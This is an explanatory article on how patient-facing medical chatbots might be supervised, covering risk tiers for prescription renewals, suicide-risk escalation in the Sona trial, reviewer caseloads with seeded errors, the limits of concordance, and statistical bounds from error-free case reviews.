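- **Medium risk:** A clinician confirms what the software suggests, such as an overdue kidney test.
- **High risk:** Diagnosis and starting or adjusting a drug stay "human-in-the-loop".
- **Critical:** In an emergency such as shock or dangerously high potassium, a clinician is in command and the system has an explicit emergency route.

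Nobody has built or tested this system. Zhu and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for their high-risk level but don't explain how it differs from the confirmation required at medium risk. Presumably a clinician could confirm a kidney test from a summary but would have to work through a diagnosis herself.

The scheme is for software that advises clinicians on heart failure, but it can apply to three messages from a woman who takes lisinopril, a drug also used for heart failure.

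A patient might ask whether the potassium warning in her medicine leaflet covers salt substitutes. It does, because many contain potassium, and a chatbot could safely tell her so using pharmacist-approved text. But if she adds that she has used one for months and now feels weak, she may have dangerously high potassium and needs urgent assessment. Zhu and colleagues account for this by basing the risk level on the patient's condition and any missing information, as well as on the task. In breast cancer care, Sidiropoulou and colleagues would let AI repeat stable, clinician-approved information but not advise on new symptoms.

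Next she asks to renew her prescription at the same dose, a request that Zhu and colleagues don't classify. It seems medium risk if she feels well and has recent blood pressure readings and kidney tests, and high risk if any of these are missing or she reports a new symptom. At either level, a clinician would decide before the prescription reached the pharmacy, so this reading of the scheme rules out the later phases of Utah's plan for Doctronic.

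The software could do part of the safety check. Zhu and colleagues want it to block or downgrade a recommendation if essential data are missing or out of date. *Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem* similarly proposes that a system giving diet advice must ask for any required laboratory value it lacks or decline to advise. An inspector could test such a rule in an afternoon by deleting the potassium result from a test patient's record.

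Finally, she tells the chatbot that she has thought about killing herself. This is critical, so the chatbot should give her crisis contacts at once and a clinician should take over the assessment. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* supports leaving the assessment to a person, because it found that chatbots agreed adequately with experts about very low and very high risk but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between.

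Other schemes would probably treat the leaflet question and the suicidal thoughts similarly, but they differ on prescribing. *From Algorithm to Bedside* puts autonomous prescribing in a "red zone" of uses to avoid unless formal evidence and governance are in place. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a report on a workshop held by a health technology institute, describes a level at which software follows an approved algorithm to tell patients to change their dose of blood pressure medication. Clinicians would step in only if a reading crossed a safety threshold.

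Workshop participants also thought that people could not review every chatbot message at scale. Some participants were developers and investors, who would gain from less review, but the staffing figures for a busy service support their view. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests deciding when to reduce review by expanding what a system may do only as evidence of its safety accumulates. A service would then have to specify how much evidence is enough.

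### When the chatbot calls for a clinician

Escalation works only if the system recognises the danger, a clinician responds and the patient answers. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested the whole sequence with a wellness chatbot called Sona. At least one of them works for the company Digital Therapeutics.

In the first phase, 624 adults filled in a depression questionnaire, and 81 reported thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. The app immediately showed them crisis lines and alerted counsellors through a staff messaging channel. The counsellor who took the case marked it with an "eyes" emoji to let colleagues know, and telephoned the participant. Counsellors made the first call after 11 minutes on average, but reached only 25 of the 81 people.

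For the second phase, the team recruited 650 people with at least mild symptoms and let counsellors send text messages as well. A language model also checked each transcript for signs of suicidal thoughts after the conversation ended. Over 30 days, 172 people set off 284 alerts, and counsellors reached 73 of those people, or 42 per cent.

The counsellors completed 71 assessments. In 30 of these, the participant answered no to every question about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. In only one did the counsellor find that the participant was thinking about suicide at the time. That person had also set off an alert a month earlier but had not responded to calls, emails or texts. This time the person replied by text and described a concrete plan. The counsellor couldn't reach the emergency contact, so she called the county crisis service, which arranged a visit with the police. The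 person denied any intent to die, and the crisis service followed up.

A service's contract should require it to report how many patients it reaches, because an 11-minute response time alone would make it look excellent. The contract should also say what staff must do when nobody answers. More than half of the people counsellors never reached in the second phase kept talking to Sona, so the chatbot might have been able to help arrange a call. The service should also publish the hours when clinicians are on duty. Sona had round-the-clock clinician cover on only five days a week, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend.

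Some of the 30 negative assessments may not have been false alarms. Someone may have had passing thoughts of death a week earlier, or may not want to admit them to a stranger on the telephone. An unnecessary call also does much less harm than a missed crisis, so a service should accept quite a few unnecessary calls, but not so many that counsellors stop taking alerts seriously.

Even a very accurate detector will raise many false alarms if real crises are rare. In a separate test on dialogues labelled by experts, Sona's detector flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 without any warning signs. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real sessions with a mental health chatbot, clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations. At that rate, a detector as accurate as Sona's would correctly flag 100 of every 10,000 conversations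 and wrongly flag about 64. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained such content, it would raise 10 real alerts and about 65 false ones. False alarms would probably be more common in practice, because the comparison dialogues in the test left out ambiguous cases.

A service can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more people in danger. If counsellors can't keep up with the alerts, enrolling fewer patients would be safer. *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also recommends ranking alerts by priority and having testers try to defeat the escalation triggers. Its framework is expert consensus in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the abstract reports no trial of it.

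To estimate how many cases the system misses, a service has to review sessions that were not escalated. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians read about 340 sessions that the chatbot's safety detector had not flagged but a second AI system had. They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. A service could repeat this check every month and also review a small random sample of sessions, in case both systems miss the same kind of message.

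### A reviewer with the time and power to refuse

Someone has to be responsible for each case. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes rules for who may act on an AI system's output, who must supervise or sign for it, and when a second person must review it. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* proposes that advanced practice nurses, including nurse practitioners, read the output first and leave diagnoses, medication changes and orders to authorised clinicians. This could save physicians time, but neither proposal has been tested.

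The Sona trial did test a way to stop cases from getting lost. Software kept prompting clinicians until they recorded the outcome of each alert, and all 365 alerts across the two phases had complete records. This shows that a clinic can make sure somebody deals with every case, but not that the case is handled well.

Inspectors can also use the log to assess whether reviewers are free to refuse. If a reviewer has approved 5,000 renewals in a row, the system may be excellent, or refusing may be too difficult. Inspectors could then check whether a refusal takes ten more clicks than an approval, or whether the company pays doctors per approved prescription.

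The supervising clinician also needs enough time to review chatbot conversations, but apparently no trial has established how many she can safely review in a day. Laboratories that screen cervical smears have a similar problem, because technicians look for rare abnormalities in slides that are mostly normal. US federal rules allow a technician to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Within that maximum, a supervisor sets each technician's limit based on performance and reassesses it every six months. Laboratories also have to recheck at least 10 per cent of the cases that each technician judged normal.

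Medical chatbot services could copy this approach. At five minutes a case, a clinician who spends six hours a day reading could review 72 cases. The service could start with that cap and lower it for clinicians who miss too many errors. Since it doesn't know how many real errors a clinician has missed, it would have to estimate her miss rate by including some cases with known errors.

Airport security tests its screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A prescription renewal service could add an invented case to the doctor's queue, with a swollen lip mentioned halfway through the transcript. The software would stop the case from reaching a pharmacy, and a supervisor would record whether the doctor caught the problem.

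A few seeded errors aren't enough for a reliable score. A doctor who catches all 30 seeded errors could still be missing up to about 10 per cent of such errors. If she reviews 72 cases a day and one in every 50 is seeded, she would need about 21 working days to see 30. Seeding would also make errors less rare, which might help her stay alert.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and errors that people invent may be easier to spot than those a chatbot makes. Real errors from earlier cases, with the patient's details changed, would probably work best. Managers should use the results to adjust caseloads and training, not to punish doctors, because doctors who fear punishment may refuse safe prescription renewals to protect their scores.

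### What the reviewer and the patient can see

The reviewer needs the patient's medical record and the full transcript of the conversation, as in the g-AMIE trial, because a summary can leave out a symptom such as a swollen lip. The transcript should then go into the record, where the patient's regular doctor can find it.

Sona had no such connection, because its alerts stayed in the company's own system. Of the 73 people whom counsellors reached in the second phase, 44 were already getting mental health support, and their own therapists would not automatically have learned about the alert. An inspector could check for this connection by choosing 20 patients and asking their regular clinics to find the chatbot conversation in each patient's chart.

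Patients need to know who reads what they write. Shen and colleagues found that only 3 of 24 reports on chatbots for people with cancer described telling users that they were talking to AI, although some other teams may have done so without reporting it. Sona told participants that a member of the care team would contact them if their answers raised safety concerns. In seven interviews, people generally welcomed the contact but were surprised by it, including some who remembered the notice. One suggested putting the warning on its own page at sign-up instead of in the terms of service.

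The notice should also say when nobody is reading the messages. If a patient believes that a nurse follows every conversation, he may type that he has taken an overdose and wait for her to respond. The simplest way to check whether patients understand this is to ask them what they think would happen if they wrote something alarming on a Saturday night.

### What agreement with a doctor leaves out

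Utah decides when to reduce physician review partly by measuring concordance, the share of cases in which the AI system and a clinician reach the same decision. Concordance is easy to calculate, but it gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose two chatbots each handle 1,000 prescription renewals and disagree with the doctor about 20, so both score 98 per cent. The first chatbot's disagreements are all about whether to supply 30 or 90 days of tablets. The second would renew lisinopril for five patients with swollen lips, which can be a sign of a dangerous reaction to the drug.

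Using concordance as the measure also assumes that the clinician is always right. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, cite a study in which AI and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. The person was wrong in nearly half of their disagreements. Extracting data is much simpler than treating a patient, but the result shows why someone should examine disagreements before assuming the software is wrong.

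Agreement between the doctor and the chatbot is just as ambiguous. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that it may reflect overreliance, so agreement can rise as supervision gets worse. The two may also agree only because both are missing the same blood test.

For a better measure, some doctors could decide from the full record before seeing the AI's decision. A panel could then judge the disagreements and grade how much harm each mistake would have done. It should also check some of the agreements for errors that the doctor and the software share.

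The strongest evidence would come from patients' health. PHTI's participants prefer outcomes, such as how quickly blood pressure is controlled, to measures of process. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend assigning patients at random where that is feasible. A trial could compare AI renewals with ordinary care on missed doses, blood pressure and hospital admissions, but it would need very many patients to detect a rare harm. Concordance would still be a useful warning sign, because a sudden fall from, say, 97 to 90 per cent would probably mean that something had changed in the software, the patients or the reviewers.

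### How many clean cases are enough?

A service may review hundreds of cases without finding a serious error and still have a dangerous system. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

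The rule follows from the chance of seeing no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

This gives the bounds mentioned earlier, 1.2 per cent after 250 clean cases and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. If reviewers found one serious error, they would need about 4,750 cases in total to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent.

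A service that reviews 10 per cent of its renewals would have to issue 30,000 to collect those 3,000 cases, or 60,000 if it reviews 5 per cent. If the true rate of serious errors were 0.1 per cent, 30,000 renewals would contain about 30 of them, and with 10 per cent reviewed, about 27 would go unreviewed.

These figures assume that reviewers catch every serious error in the cases they read. If they catch only a share s, the bound rises to about 3/(n × s). The table's last column sets s at 30 per cent, roughly the rate at which doctors caught planted errors in drafted portal messages.

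| Reviewed cases with no serious error found | Total cases needed at 10% sampling | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 2,500 | 1.2% | 4% |
| 1,250 | 12,500 | 0.24% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 30,000 | 0.1% | 0.33% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

The second row matches the 1,250 cases that doctors would review in the first two phases of Utah's original plan for Doctronic, although they would read every case rather than a sample. A service could use seeded errors to estimate its own value for s instead of borrowing one from an experiment.

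The rule also depends on counting the right cases. In *Beyond Simulations*, a random sample of 600 conversations contained no case in which the chatbot failed to give crisis resources to someone who needed them. The paper correctly calculates that such failures occur in at most 0.5 per cent of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The rule doesn't work for so few cases, and the full formula gives an upper bound of 39 per cent for conversations of that kind. A company could honestly publish the 0.5 per cent figure, but most readers would mistake it for the upper bound in conversations about suicide or self-harm.

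Finding no errors in 3,000 prescription renewals, mostly for blood pressure tablets, is little evidence that a service renews blood thinners safely. The service should review extra cases of the riskiest drugs, where it is most likely to find serious faults. It also needs a separate random sample to estimate how common errors are overall, because cases chosen for their risk would make the whole service look worse than it is.

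### After an update

Software's clean record may be weak evidence that a new version is safe. Rebuilding that record after every small correction would be excessive, but a company shouldn't decide alone which changes are small.

PHTI describes an alternative in which a regulator or purchaser approves a principle, such as safe medication adjustment, instead of a particular model. A company that had validated its dosing rules could then update the underlying model without a full new submission, and monitoring would continue. This is reasonable for fixed dosing rules, but a new language model might collect worse information from patients. If the interview no longer included a question about swelling, for example, the dosing rules could be correct and still be applied to a patient whose swelling had been missed.

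Companies therefore need tests of whole conversations that they can repeat cheaply. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes VERA-MH, an open-source test in which software plays the patient. Researchers used ten patient profiles written by clinicians to generate 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. To check the method, three clinicians independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. All the raters worked for Spring Health, a mental health company. A developer could run such a test after every update, but even 90 conversations without a failure would leave an upper bound of 3.3 per cent on the failure rate. The test could catch an obviously worse version, but it couldn't show that a new version was safe enough to work alone.

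Zhu et al. and Poursoltan et al. also recommend silent testing, in which a new system runs in the background and nobody acts on its output. This works well for a final decision, since two versions can judge the same transcript, but less well for an interview, because the patient's next answer depends on what the chatbot just asked. After a major update, it would be safer to restore prior approval for a while, so that a doctor reads the new version's real interviews before anything reaches a pharmacy.

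Performance can also decline without an update, as patients, drugs and guidelines change. Yang and colleagues argue that incident reports are a poor way to detect gradual decline. They propose regular checks, with separate results for different groups of patients and a set response if performance gets worse. Patients, pharmacists and doctors still need an easy way to report sudden harm, and some of Utah's newer agreements restore full review after a severe incident. But if a service that used to escalate 28 per cent of renewals now escalates 15 per cent, with the same drugs and similar patients, a clinician should read the cases it no longer escalates, even if nobody has reported harm.
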